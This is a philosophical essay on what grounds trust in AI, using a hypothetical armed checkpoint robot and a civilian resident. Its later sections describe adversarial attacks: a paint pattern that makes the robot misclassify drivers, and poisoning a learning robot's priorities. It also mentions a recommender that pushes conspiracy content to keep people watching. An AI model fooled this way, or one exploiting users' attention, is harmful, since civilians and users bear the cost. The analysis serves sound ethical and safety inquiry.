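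The conclusion depends on how much detail one uses to describe what the machine will do. A taxi passenger can't predict which streets a good driver will take through heavy traffic, but can predict that the taxi will arrive. Greater autonomy might likewise make the robot's movements harder to predict while making it more certain that the resident gets past alive. In an interview, Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives an example that shows the limits of this reply. A commander tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The commander doesn't know how it will move through the room, which may not matter, but also doesn't know whom it will consider hostile. Predicting that the robot will shoot only people it considers hostile is no reassurance if nobody can predict who those people will be. Danks thinks that predicting this requires knowing what the system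 prioritises and what actions it has available.

A person can understand why the robot acts without having reason to welcome what it does. An insurgent who had stolen the design files might understand the robot better than any soldier at the checkpoint, and would use that understanding to get a bomb past it. Thick trust is a better-informed kind of predictive trust. It lets the soldier predict what the robot will do in new situations, but it doesn't by itself entitle anyone to the robot's restraint.

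RUSI, a British defence think tank, holds that people trust an AI system when they have certain expectations of its behaviour "without reference to intentionality or morality". This is compatible with most of what Roff and Danks want, because a machine can have priorities without having intentions. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, is closer to Roff and Danks, and thinks that trusting an autonomous system means trusting something like its judgement, which requires a deeper understanding of its values and preferences. Mayer also observes that people come to regard an autonomous function as mere automation once they are comfortable with it, so a soldier may stop asking why a robot acts as it does before he understands why.

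### What a handler, an exercise or a new contract could teach

Roff and Danks suggest three changes to military practice and think an army might need all of them. One is to give each robot a specialist handler, much as armies do with dogs. Mayer, reporting their argument, describes this person as a "liaison officer" who works closely with the system to learn its logic, motivations and processes. The rest of the unit then trusts the robot because they trust the officer.

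A handler could learn a lot about a robot that is not in any test report. She might notice that it slows down when a face is half covered, and work out over several weeks that it is waiting for a clearer image and has not marked the person as a threat. But unlike a dog, a robot can have different priorities overnight because of a software update, even if its walk and voice stay the same. Her understanding of its priorities would then be out of date.

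The handler's trust is also hard to pass on to others. A man can trust his sister, who trusts her hairdresser, without having any reason to lend the hairdresser money. The unit would have to trust the handler as a judge of robots, and her judgment may worsen if she becomes attached to the machine. Mayer mentions that people have formed emotional attachments to bomb-disposal robots. The resident would also need a reason to believe the handler, who to her is another foreign soldier.

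Another remedy is for the whole unit to train with the robot, from boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) describes soldiers training their robots in game environments. Such training mainly shows soldiers what the robot does, and they have to guess why, though the designers can help. In a study Mayer cites, displaying a squad robot's intent and logic improved the squad's awareness and understanding of the situation.

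A unit can learn only a limited amount about a robot's dispositions by watching it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot goes through 300 staged encounters with unarmed people and never fires. A robot that wrongly fired in one encounter out of a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of a clean run (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The exercise is therefore fair evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is far below. At a checkpoint with nine hundred people a day, a 1% rate would mean nine wrongful shootings a day. To show in the same way that the rate was below one in a million, the unit would need about three million clean encounters. A simulator could run that many, but only with the kinds of people and accidents that its designers had thought of.

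These numbers support Roff and Danks's view that soldiers need to know the reasons for the robot's behaviour as well as its record. Mayer, citing their article, adds that the training setting matters, since basic training carries little risk and a realistic exercise is closer to battle. But even a realistic exercise is about fighting, so soldiers will not learn how the robot responds to the woman running from a falling wall unless somebody plays her.

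The remaining remedy is to change how armies develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. This comes closest to giving soldiers the reasons at first hand. The developer could tell them which the robot prioritises when finding bombs conflicts with sparing people and, as Danks urges in the interview, in which contexts it will probably fail. But if the robot learned its behaviour from data, the developer may not know the reasons either. The handler's experience and the unit's exercises can't reach the resident, but this information could if the army published it in her language, although the insurgent would read it too.

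*What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British defence training card meant to start discussions in project teams, lists the remedies differently. It credits Roff and Danks with proposing better training, transparent design and continuous evaluation, and matches each with a requirement in the defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI. The card leaves out the handler, the one person whose job was to know a particular machine well. Continuous evaluation is a useful addition, because it could reveal that the robot's dispositions had changed since the unit trained with it.

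### Obligations from functions

Even if a soldier understood perfectly well that the robot shoots at anyone who runs, the robot would hardly be trustworthy. To say which dispositions would make it trustworthy, companies and governments tend to list properties such as safety, fairness, transparency and explainability. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that these lists don't explain why anything belongs on them and may describe a machine that is merely reliable.

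Their own answer is that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations. More exactly, something is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations to do that task, and the closer it comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is. When people call something trustworthy without naming a task, they mean that it comes close enough on all the tasks that matter in the conversation. Which tasks matter depends on the kind of thing they are discussing and their own practical interests, and how strong each disposition has to be also depends on the conversation. A doctor's patients and the hospital's stakeholders, for example, may have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy. The soldier, thinking of bombs, could therefore be correct in calling the robot trustworthy when the resident would not be.

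Since it is doubtful that machines have goodwill or virtues, Simion and Kelp look for obligations that don't require any psychology. Hawley's commitments are inadequate for this purpose, even if a machine could take them on through its design. A cancer-detection system with a design flaw that prevents it from recognising the simplest tumours could do everything its design requires and still be less trustworthy than a system that finds them. Hawley could reply that the role of cancer detector brings further commitments, but a design plan belongs to a particular product, and no plan exists for cancer detectors in general. Hawley also counts avoiding commitments as one way of being trustworthy, but a self-driving car that would not commit to taking anyone anywhere is not trustworthy.

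Simion and Kelp therefore derive a machine's obligations from its functions, which are of two kinds. A design function comes from what the designers intended, and a thing can have one without ever performing it, as some failed inventions do. An etiological function comes from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which benefited those ancestors and helps explain why hearts still exist. Knives likewise have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut, which benefited people, so they kept making them. When the two kinds of function conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Cancer detectors continue to exist because they find tumours, so the flawed detector is untrustworthy whatever its designers intended.

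These obligations hold only within limits. A heart ought to beat at a certain rate, and it ought to pump blood when it beats at that rate and is connected to arteries and veins in the usual way. The usual connections are its "normal conditions". In later replies to critics, Kelp and Simion give the example of a satellite navigation device that nobody installs in a car. It breaches no obligation by failing to guide anyone, because it is not in normal conditions. A device in a car that nobody drives is in normal conditions but isn't functioning, so it breaches none either.

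### The checkpoint robot's functions

If the developer intended the robot to find weapons, compare faces with the army's list, fire on attackers and hold fire on everyone else, those are its design functions. Its etiological functions depend on why robots of its type still exist. Armies probably kept buying them because earlier ones kept bombs away from garrisons. Sparing civilians is an etiological function only if it also helped keep the type in existence, for instance because armies stopped buying a rival model after it shot shoppers in a market. If civilian deaths never affected what armies bought, the robot's obligation to spare the resident rests on the developer's intention alone.

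Even that may not hold if the developer sincerely designed the robot to wait when in doubt, but armies have kept buying this type because units with impatient settings lost fewer soldiers. Waiting is then part of the design, but shooting early is what has reliably protected garrisons. On Simion and Kelp's rule, the etiological norm takes priority over the design norm, so a robot that hesitates before shooting the resident is malfunctioning. The rule gave the right result for cancer patients because the detectors existed to benefit them, but its result here is alarming because the checkpoint robot does not exist to benefit the resident.

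Simion and Kelp accept the general point. On their view, an AI system should be safe and just insofar as being so helps explain why its type continues to exist. This suggests that, in practice, laws and scandals can change what a machine ought to do by changing which machines survive. The resident would also have to study the history of military procurement to find out whether the robot ought to spare her. It is not clear which history she should study, because the robot could count as a checkpoint robot, a sentry gun or a security camera that somebody has armed.

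### Can a function oblige anything?

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being with a mind set on navigating vehicles for her whole life, and who has survived because she is good at it. She has both kinds of function, as a navigation device does, but she surely has no obligation to navigate. Choi considers several ways to get from functions to obligations. If the device had a positive attitude to navigating well, navigating would be rational for it, but that would not make it obligatory. Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must protect their own existence would help only if the device had to function well to survive, and somebody would still have to justify the law. Virtue ethics might connect functions with obligations, but Simion and Kelp have already set virtues aside as too human.

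Kelp and Simion reply that functional items are obliged to fulfil their functions only when functioning normally in normal conditions. This deals with devices still in their boxes, but not with Choi's navigator, who could be in a working car on an open road and still be free to say that she would rather be a painter. A better reply might be that persons can reject the purposes that others give them and a navigation device can't. The "ought" would then be a standard for judging the device, as when a mechanic says that a car ought to start in the cold.

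That is a good sense of "ought", but it may be too weak for trust. Kelp and Simion argue that functional norms warrant normative expectations, so a machine can betray people if betrayal consists in failing such an expectation. They add that those who deny this must explain away a great deal of ordinary talk, since people say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's wreck. Choi, for another purpose, distinguishes being obliged to do something from owing it to someone. Rich people may be obliged to give to the poor because it is right, without owing it to any particular poor person, and a poor person who received nothing would have no cause to feel betrayed. A functional norm seems even further from a debt to anyone. A heart that stops has failed by the standard for hearts, but it has not wronged its owner. The resident can say in this sense that the robot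 ought to hold its fire, if that is one of its functions, but it doesn't follow that the robot owes this to her.

Choi's other objection concerns doing more than one has to. A device that navigates without any obligation to do so seems at least as trustworthy as one that navigates just as dependably because it is obliged to. Kelp and Simion compare two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. Parents may prefer that nursery, but they have no reason to trust it more. If it served more fruit instead, parents might well trust it more, but it would then be doing something it ought to do, because it would be meeting moral and social norms about feeding children.

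It is a fair reply, though it relies on moral norms that Kelp and Simion don't extend to machines. Suppose the robot drags a wounded woman out of the road, although nobody built or bought such robots for rescue. On the functional account, this can't make it more trustworthy. The resident would probably disagree, but she would have some grounds for caution, since a robot that followed her home would also be exceeding its task.

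### Trustworthy at the wrong task

YouTube's recommender system chooses which videos to offer a viewer next, and its function is to keep people watching. Suppose it does this superbly, partly by offering conspiracy theories. The philosopher Adam Carter uses this example to pose a dilemma for Simion and Kelp's account. If every kind of function creates obligations that bear on trustworthiness, the recommender is maximally trustworthy, which sounds absurd. They could restrict the account to systems whose function is to represent something accurately, such as cancer detectors, but then many useful systems, including one that writes computer code, could not be trustworthy at all.

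Rune Nyrup raises the same example and traces the problem to Simion and Kelp's starting point, which was simple tools. A knife's function serves the person holding it, who is also the person who needs to trust it. But people also build machines to work against the people who depend on them, by exploiting their attention or collecting their data. Such a machine may fulfil all its functions and still give its users no reason to trust it.

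Kelp and Simion answer that trustworthiness is always primarily trustworthiness to do something. The recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function and so no obligation that it could be disposed to meet. They point out that someone can be a trustworthy gang member, and that promptly carrying out a killing ordered by his boss counts in his favour as a gang member. Moral norms govern whether and how we should use the recommender, but they do not affect how trustworthy it is.

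This account is more useful to the resident than it may seem. Suppose the army uses the robot to record everyone's movements, and it never misses a face. She can agree that it is a trustworthy recorder and still ask whether it is trustworthy at sparing the unarmed. If the robot has no such function, then on this account it is not, and she should keep her distance. Similarly, the gangster's boss can rely on him to kill, and that same reliability gives his victim a reason to avoid him.

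Calling a robot "trustworthy" without naming the task can mislead people. An army that announces "trustworthy" robots may be right about the tasks that matter to the army. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) describes whose trust military AI is supposed to need: defence personnel must be willing to use it, the public must trust the defence forces, and allies must have confidence in one another's systems. That list leaves out the people who live where the machines will operate, who may hear the army's announcement and think it applies to them.

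Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations but derives those obligations from the machine's role in a social practice. The machine should meet the norms that ought to govern that role, allowing for how its arrival changes the practice. Nyrup's example is medical diagnosis, which among other things helps patients understand their illness and choose treatment. A diagnostic system need not explain itself as long as doctors can do the explaining. If doctors leave so much to the system that they lose their own understanding, the system acquires an obligation to explain.

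At the checkpoint this is a clear improvement. The robot has taken over a sentry's role, and a sentry ought to show restraint toward civilians whether or not restraint helps sell robots. The change in the practice also matters, because a human sentry could hear a resident's complaint and call an officer. If the robot replaces him, either it must be able to pass on complaints or the army must post someone who can.

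Kelp and Simion have two objections. The first is that some practices have unjust ends, which a machine could serve perfectly. Nyrup hints at a way out by defining social practices as patterns of behaviour that let people coordinate for everyone's benefit or hold one another properly accountable. Their second objection is that, on this definition, whatever the recommender takes part in may not be a social practice at all. The same could be true of an occupation. If the checkpoint benefits only the army and nobody can hold the army to account, Nyrup's definition would leave the robot with no role from which the resident could derive any obligation, even though she most needs one in such a town.

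The other objection is that moral norms would spread too widely, because machines have replaced people all over manufacturing and it seems implausible that a factory machine is subject to morality. This one is less convincing. A welding arm that swings through the space where people walk is not trustworthy to work beside, however good its welds, and one can say so without blaming the arm. The norm that a worker must not injure colleagues can set the standard for the machine, while the factory's owners answer for any breach. In the same way, a sentry's duties could set the standard for the checkpoint robot while the army remained answerable to the resident. (Fei Song goes further and places trust in the whole network of people and machines, which makes the developers' goodwill part of the ground.)

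### When an attacker chooses the conditions

Both versions of the account describe what a machine does under roughly normal conditions, which an attacker tries to disrupt. In Danks's example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's perception system classify it as a speed-limit sign. Danks calls this kind of attack, in which the attacker never touches the car, "passive hacking", and expects that an enemy will always find some way to make an autonomous weapon misperceive its surroundings, because every system has vulnerabilities.

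Suppose the insurgent discovers that a certain pattern of paint on a van makes the robot classify the driver as an attacker, and has someone paint the bakery's van that way overnight. In the morning the robot fires on the resident driving it. Earlier robots of its type worked among ordinary vans, so one could argue that the robot was outside normal conditions. If so, like the navigation device in its box, it breached no obligation, and it is as trustworthy as it was the day before.

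Simion and Kelp needn't accept this. A lock that held only while nobody tried to pick it would be a bad lock, and guard robots have presumably survived as a type because they stopped people who were trying to get past them. Normal conditions for a guard therefore include enemies and some deceit. But because a history of success fixes those conditions, they include only the kinds of deceit that earlier robots faced and beat, and the insurgent has every reason to look for a new kind.

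An attack also changes what it means for a disposition to be strong. A natural measure of strength is how often the robot gets things right across the conditions it meets.

| Condition | Share of vans | Chance that the robot misjudges the van |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 98% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Heavy rain | 1.99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The unlucky paint pattern | 0.01% | 9 in 10 |

Multiplying each share by its chance of error and adding the results gives an overall error rate of about 1 in 4,800. That might satisfy a buyer, and it describes the resident's risk well enough as long as nobody is choosing the vans. Once the insurgent chooses them, every van he sends has the paint pattern and the error rate is 90%. The robot's dispositions are the same in both cases. In a hostile setting, a ground for trust would have to depend on the worst row that an enemy can find and has the means to use, and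 the average is nearly irrelevant. Danks similarly argues that since no system is impossible to trick, designers should make tricking it more trouble than it is worth to the adversary.

An enemy can also change the dispositions themselves. Roff and Danks distinguish a weapon's ability to plan from its ability to learn. A robot that plans but doesn't learn keeps the priorities it arrived with, so the insurgent has to deceive it again each time. If it learns from what happens at the checkpoint, his bomber disguised as a baker can change those priorities. What the handler knew about the robot and what the unit saw in training would then be out of date, even though no one had touched its software.

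*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further. It compares AI systems that appear to follow norms to a courtroom recording, which can produce the same words as a witness without being bound by the norms of testimony. On this view, their good behaviour breaks down in novel contexts, under adversarial pressure and when objectives conflict, because the norms never governed anything in the system. If so, the robot's restraint is least dependable when the resident most needs it. But breakdown under pressure comes in degrees, and frightened soldiers break down too, so a failure under attack doesn't by itself prove that there was no real disposition. Tests are needed to establish how well the dispositions of present AI models hold up.

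Engineers could try to give the robot a further disposition, to stop and hold fire whenever conditions are not normal. The robot would then have to recognise abnormal conditions, and Danks says that engineers are good at building systems that work reliably in a particular context but not so good at building ones that recognise which context they are in. Even if the robot could do this, the insurgent would need only to make conditions look strange, perhaps with a smoke canister, to get a bomb past it. The resident would still prefer a robot with this disposition, though the soldier beside it might well not.

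Danks recommends that a person assess the system and its surroundings before each mission and decide whether it should start. He doesn't think an off switch solves the problem, because an enemy will try to press it. His approach suits a missile better than a sentry, because a sentry's surroundings can change during its shift. The officer who decides at dawn whether the checkpoint robot should start sees an empty road, and the painted van may not arrive until noon.

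## The user's reasons for relying as the ground

If the resident knew everything about the checkpoint robot's dispositions, she would know whether it was safe to cross. She doesn't, so she has to decide each morning from what she has seen, heard and read. Some philosophers think this is the same kind of decision as whether to walk over an old bridge. On their view, people can only rely on machines, never trust them, so what matters is whether they have good reason to rely on them. That would make the ground of her attitude easier to examine, because reasons for relying depend on evidence and stakes, and one can quantify both.

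### The case that people can only rely on machines

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission said that people should be able to trust AI, meaning both the technology and the organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects to including the technology. In Ryan's analysis, trust has five components. The person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. The other party must also be capable of betrayal and must act from a suitable motive, either goodwill or a commitment to what the relationship requires. A self-driving car can meet the first three conditions. Ryan adds that people who never chose to hand a task to an AI system can also be vulnerable to it.

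Machines don't meet the conditions for trust that concern motive and betrayal. Ryan argues that nothing matters to a system without feelings, so it can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. Ryan discusses Herman Tavani's story about a future car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, but Johnny won't drive through a red light and resists when Tavani tries to take control. Tavani feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal, because its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

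AI systems could qualify for trust in the merely predictive sense, but Ryan denies that this is trust. In an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he is afraid of legal trouble. If they know this, they may rely on his good behaviour, but they don't trust him. Onora O'Neill makes the related point that we expect competent people with the same evidence to agree about how reliable someone is, but we don't expect them all to place the same trust in that person.

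Ryan also has a practical reason for not calling machines trustworthy, which is that doing so may make it easier for their makers to blame the machines for failures. Andreas Matthias has argued that it would be unfair to blame developers for what a learning machine does, since they don't fully control it. Ryan replies that a carmaker could hardly avoid responsibility for a crash by pointing out how independent the car was. In a system that combines people and software, Ryan would have us trust the people and rely on the software. An eBay customer, for example, trusts the company to deal fairly and relies on its algorithms to work. Likewise, the resident at the checkpoint might rely on the robot, but she could only trust the army.

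Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. Al draws on Karen Jones and Simpson, who explain trust as a practice that helps people cope with being vulnerable to one another. This practice works only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. Animals and institutions may be able to do this, but narrow AI, a system built for a limited range of tasks, cannot. Al therefore thinks talk of trust in AI misdirects people, who should trust those who can respond to that trust and answer for it.

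An engineer could build a robot that seemed to respond to trust. It might wait longer before classifying someone who walks toward it with empty hands held out. But it would wait just as long for someone who hated and feared it if she held out her hands the same way, so trust itself would make no difference. Al's advice is sound on this point, though it is hard to follow in an occupied town, where the people who could respond to the resident's trust may not want to.

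Ryan and Al both limit their arguments to narrow AI, which excludes many of the systems people now use. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) connects honesty with trust rather than mere reliance, so where one draws the line between the two affects which systems can be honest. A system that people can only rely on, such as the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed, can be accurate or inaccurate but neither honest nor dishonest. The concept of honesty does apply to Claude, Anthropic's model, insofar as people treat it as something fit to be trusted. The checkpoint robot seems closer to the Scientist AI. If it shows the resident a green light and then fires, it has given a false signal, but on this view it has not lied to her.

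In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, Alvarado (2023) argues that AI is above all a technology for extending what people can know, so the only kind of trust that could suit it is epistemic trust, which is trust in someone or something purely as a provider of information. Alvarado leaves open whether AI deserves even that. The idea fits the software that compares faces with the army's list. When it reports that a face doesn't match, the soldier can ask how often such reports are right. The idea fits the gun less well, because the gun doesn't provide information. But the robot fires based on its own reports, so the resident needs them to be accurate even though she doesn't see them.

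### Giving up distrust as well

Ordinary speakers ignore these distinctions and will say that they don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner as readily as they say it of a neighbour's old car. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as partly a choice about which concept of trust people should use. A good concept would distinguish trust from reliance, explain what people do, fit their feelings when something lets them down, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff thinks it wouldn't matter whether the concept covered machines if everybody shared it and understood how they were using it. In practice, people use the word in different ways without noticing. Saying that one can trust only agents then has a drawback, because one can't distrust a robot either if it isn't the sort of thing one can trust.

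This matters to the resident because distrust, as Hawley observed, carries a moral criticism that a lack of trust does not. When she says she distrusts the robot, she may mean more than that it makes too many mistakes. Ryan could advise her to say that the robot is unreliable and that she distrusts the army. That is more precise and directs her criticism at somebody who can answer it. But she would have to know who is at fault, and the army and the developer may each blame the other.

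Philip Nickel's compromise, as Viehoff describes it, is that we trust a system when we give it discretion over something we value and expect it to serve its purpose as it ought to, but we blame its designers if it fails. This lets people speak of trusting a machine without letting its makers escape responsibility. This account fits a doctor who adopts a diagnostic system better than it fits the resident, who never gave the robot discretion over anything.

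Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the word "trust" but makes reliance the basic notion. Reliance on AI should be appropriate, efficient and calibrated, meaning that people rely on a system because of what it can actually do. Trust is a measure of how efficient that reliance is, given how much effort people put into monitoring the system and what they expect to gain from it. If two soldiers get equally good results from the robot, but one checks its screen every minute and the other once an hour, the one who checks less trusts it more. On this account, all reliance involves some degree of trust, which experimenters can measure.

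The measure works best for people who could monitor a machine and choose not to. The resident doesn't check the robot's screen because the army won't let her near it, so it would be wrong to count this as a high level of trust. Ferrario also allows trust to be high because of strong confidence in the machine's reliability, which would distinguish her from the contented soldier. But then the confidence is what matters, and so does whether she has grounds for it. Research on appropriate reliance, which Ferrario builds on, usually compares relying on a machine with relying on oneself, but the resident can't guard the road herself.

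### How sure the resident needs to be

Whatever one calls the attitude, it takes better evidence to justify relying on something when more is at stake. A little decision theory shows how much better. Let *p* be the chance that the robot behaves as the resident needs it to, *G* what she gains if it does and *L* what she loses if it doesn't, and count staying at home as 0. On average, crossing is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is more than 0 when

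*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If she could lose only as much as she could gain, anything better than an even chance is good enough. But she gains a day's wages and could lose her life. Suppose *G* is 1 and *L* is 99. Then *p* must be above 99/100, so she should cross only if the robot fails less than once in a hundred crossings. Most people would set the loss far higher. If it were a million times the gain, the robot would have to fail less than about once in a million crossings.

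She could try to find out how often the robot fails by counting failures, using the arithmetic behind the soldiers' 300 staged encounters. Suppose the robot has the same chance *f* of failing at each of *n* crossings, independently. The chance of no failures is then (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and a common standard is to rule out any *f* that would make this less than 5%. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so after *n* crossings without a failure, the highest failure rate she can't rule out is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

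Thirty uneventful crossings, or three weeks of going to work and back, therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%. To rule out rates above 1%, she needs about 300. That would take about seven months, during which she would be taking the risk she wanted evidence about.

Other people's crossings could save her the wait if, as the rule assumes, the crossings are independent and the people are like her. Nine hundred people use the checkpoint each day, so a single day without a shooting would then give her three times the evidence she needs. But nine hundred crossings on one dry day, with one version of the software, are weak evidence about a wet day or next month's update. Her neighbours' stories also come only from people who survived. She would need to know how many were killed, and the army may not publish that figure.

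### Looking inside the machine or checking how people made it

If the resident understood the robot better, she might need fewer crossings. Many philosophers and computer scientists think the best reason to rely on an algorithm is transparency, which means being able to see how it works. As Durán and Pozzi explain, Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowing how an algorithm functions as a whole, knowing how the code implements it, and knowing what happened on a particular run. If the robot turned the resident back one morning, she would want to know what happened on that run.

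Durán and Pozzi describe a method, QII, that measures how much each input influenced a decision. In one demonstration, an algorithm classified a man as having a low income despite his $14,000 in capital gains. This was surprising because only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. The man was 23, unmarried and from Vietnam, and his schooling had ended at the eleventh grade. The analysis showed that his marital status, relationship and education, not his origins, had influenced the result most. A similar report could show the resident whether the robot turned her away because of her scarf or her address.

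But the report comes from another program, which could be biased or leave out whatever its owner prefers to hide. Durán and Pozzi point out that any further program used to check that one would need checking too. The process could stop at a program simple enough for people to check, but they think reaching one would take so many steps that it would defeat the purpose. That seems too pessimistic when a fairly simple program can do the explaining. Somebody still has to check that program, though, and the resident would need that person to act in her interest.

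Seeing how a machine reaches its answers doesn't show that the answers are right. Researchers once trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by facial features, such as the curve of the mouth, and reported about 95% accuracy. Even if one could trace exactly which features led it to call a man a criminal, that would be no reason to believe he was one.

Computational reliabilism is an alternative that doesn't require seeing inside the algorithm. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. For example, a person's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is justified because counting small numbers is usually reliable, whether or not they can explain why. Durán and Nico Formanek applied this view to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies it to algorithms generally, defining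 a person as justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its developers must have specified, coded and maintained it using various "reliability indicators".

These indicators include tests of the algorithm's performance, the soundness of the science and data behind it, and scrutiny of its results by other experts. Durán and Pozzi's example of scrutiny is baricitinib, a drug that BenevolentAI's system identified as a promising treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. This exchange gave people better grounds for judging the system's output without anyone having to look inside it. According to *Beyond transparency*, such indicators also show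 that the face-reading network is unreliable, whereas transparency alone would seem to justify believing that the man is a criminal.

The resident might find this more useful than source code she can't read, but "most of the time" is much too low a standard for her. An algorithm that was right in 60% of cases would meet it, but she needs 99%. Durán and Pozzi raise a similar worry about a medical system that counts as reliable overall but misses one patient's cancer. The obvious fix is to let the stakes set the standard, as the formula does. Durán and Pozzi also warn of the "tyranny of the few", where people have only a handful of indicators and give each one too much weight. An army that publishes only one impressive test result encourages this mistake.

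A further difficulty is that computational reliabilism is an "externalist" theory, meaning that the facts that justify a belief can lie outside the believer's knowledge. If the robot is in fact reliable and well maintained, the resident could be justified in believing its green light without having heard of any test, but it would be odd to call the robot's reliability *her* reason for crossing. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* addresses a question closer to hers, namely what justifies someone in believing that an AI system is trustworthy, and gives a similar reliabilist answer. The resident might form such a belief by listening to an inspector. If the inspector were neutral and had reported on other checkpoints, where people could compare the reports with what happened later, the resident would have a reason that she could state and defend.

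### The dispute over opaque systems

Developers often cannot fully explain systems that learned their behaviour from data. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explainability isn't necessary for the kinds of trust that suit AI. On this view, people can appropriately trust a system that nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good enough evidence from past cases. Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies such systems as objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's case as stronger than Fan allows. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, favours requiring explanations.

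Medicine seems to support Baron, although Alvarado thinks trust in drugs is the wrong model for trust in AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and their patients weren't foolish to take it. But headaches don't adapt to defeat aspirin, and past cases are a good guide only as long as future cases resemble them. In a quiet town, the resident could reasonably follow Baron and count crossings. If an insurgent is looking for a case the robot has never encountered, the resident also needs some idea of why it fires, as Roff and Danks wanted for soldiers.

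She may want an explanation even if the robot never makes a mistake. Suppose the army has quietly closed the road to people from her district, and the robot turns her away for that reason. The robot has done what the army wanted, so an accuracy test would count this as a success. She can object to the policy only if she finds out about it. So Baron's argument is strongest when everyone agrees on what the system should do and nobody is trying to defeat the system.

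### What an attacker does to the odds

Suppose the developer has tested the robot honestly and found a failure rate of 0.1%. That is ten times better than the resident's standard of 1%. Now suppose an insurgent stages 10% of the encounters at the checkpoint and succeeds in making the robot fail in 20% of those. The other 90% go on as they did in the tests. The overall failure rate becomes

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or 2.09%.

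The chance that the robot behaves as it should has fallen from 99.9% to 97.91%. The resident needed more than 99%, so by her own standard she should now stay home, although the robot and the test results have not changed.

Almost all of this risk comes from the staged encounters. Even if the developer eliminated ordinary failures, the rate would only fall to 2%. To get it back below 1%, either the developer would have to make the robot harder to fool, so that the insurgent's tricks worked less than about 9% of the time, or the army would have to keep him from staging more than about 4.5% of encounters.

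She can't learn from the tests how many encounters he will stage, which depends on how many helpers he has and what he wants. His plans may also depend on what she and her neighbours do. If people start to rely on the checkpoint and crowd around it, it becomes a better target. In the formula, *p* is fixed, like the chance of ice on the road, but here *p* can fall because people acted on it. And if he knew that people were counting crossings, he could leave the first 300 alone.

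### Trust that nobody reasoned their way into

The calculations so far describe somebody who weighs the evidence and then decides. Coeckelbergh argued in a 2012 paper on trust in robots that philosophers overemphasise individual choice. On the approach he favours, people already trust one another as part of living together, rather than starting as separate individuals who then decide whom to trust. Robots can enter these relationships by appearing to us as "quasi-others". Ryan accepts that this happens but calls the result misplaced trust. Alvarado similarly notes that a practice, such as corruption, can be widespread without being justified.

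In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen extends default trust to ropes, shopping lists and the ground. To trust something to do a job, in this sense, is not to question that it will. One is disposed to accept this straight away and to brush off doubts about accepting it. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought and can concentrate on the rock. Another driver once lost control and hit Nguyen head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he no longer trusted them, because he couldn't stop being suspicious.

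People can also trust without having any reasons, as Nguyen's toddler does when he eats whatever his father gives him. Beginning climbers often have excellent reasons to trust their ropes, because they know that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but they still can't stop thinking that one might. One training method has them climb slightly above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until they are bored. The resident's crossings might have the same effect on her. After 300 of them she has evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and she may also have stopped noticing the gun. But she could easily get bored after thirty crossings, and her boredom wouldn't be evidence of a low failure rate.

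This is a good objection to the view that trust is always a conclusion from reasons, but it doesn't show that reasons are irrelevant to whether trust is warranted. Nguyen distinguishes what trust is from the basis on which someone comes to trust, and he thinks people are gullible if they adopt the unquestioning attitude too readily. One can therefore ask whether a person has good reason to stop asking questions. Often they do, since nobody could get far if every step required an inquiry. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) argues that trust is prior to distrust, both as a concept and in value. The resident has to take a lot for granted, including her own eyesight, to gather any evidence about the robot, but this doesn't mean that the robot should be one of those things.

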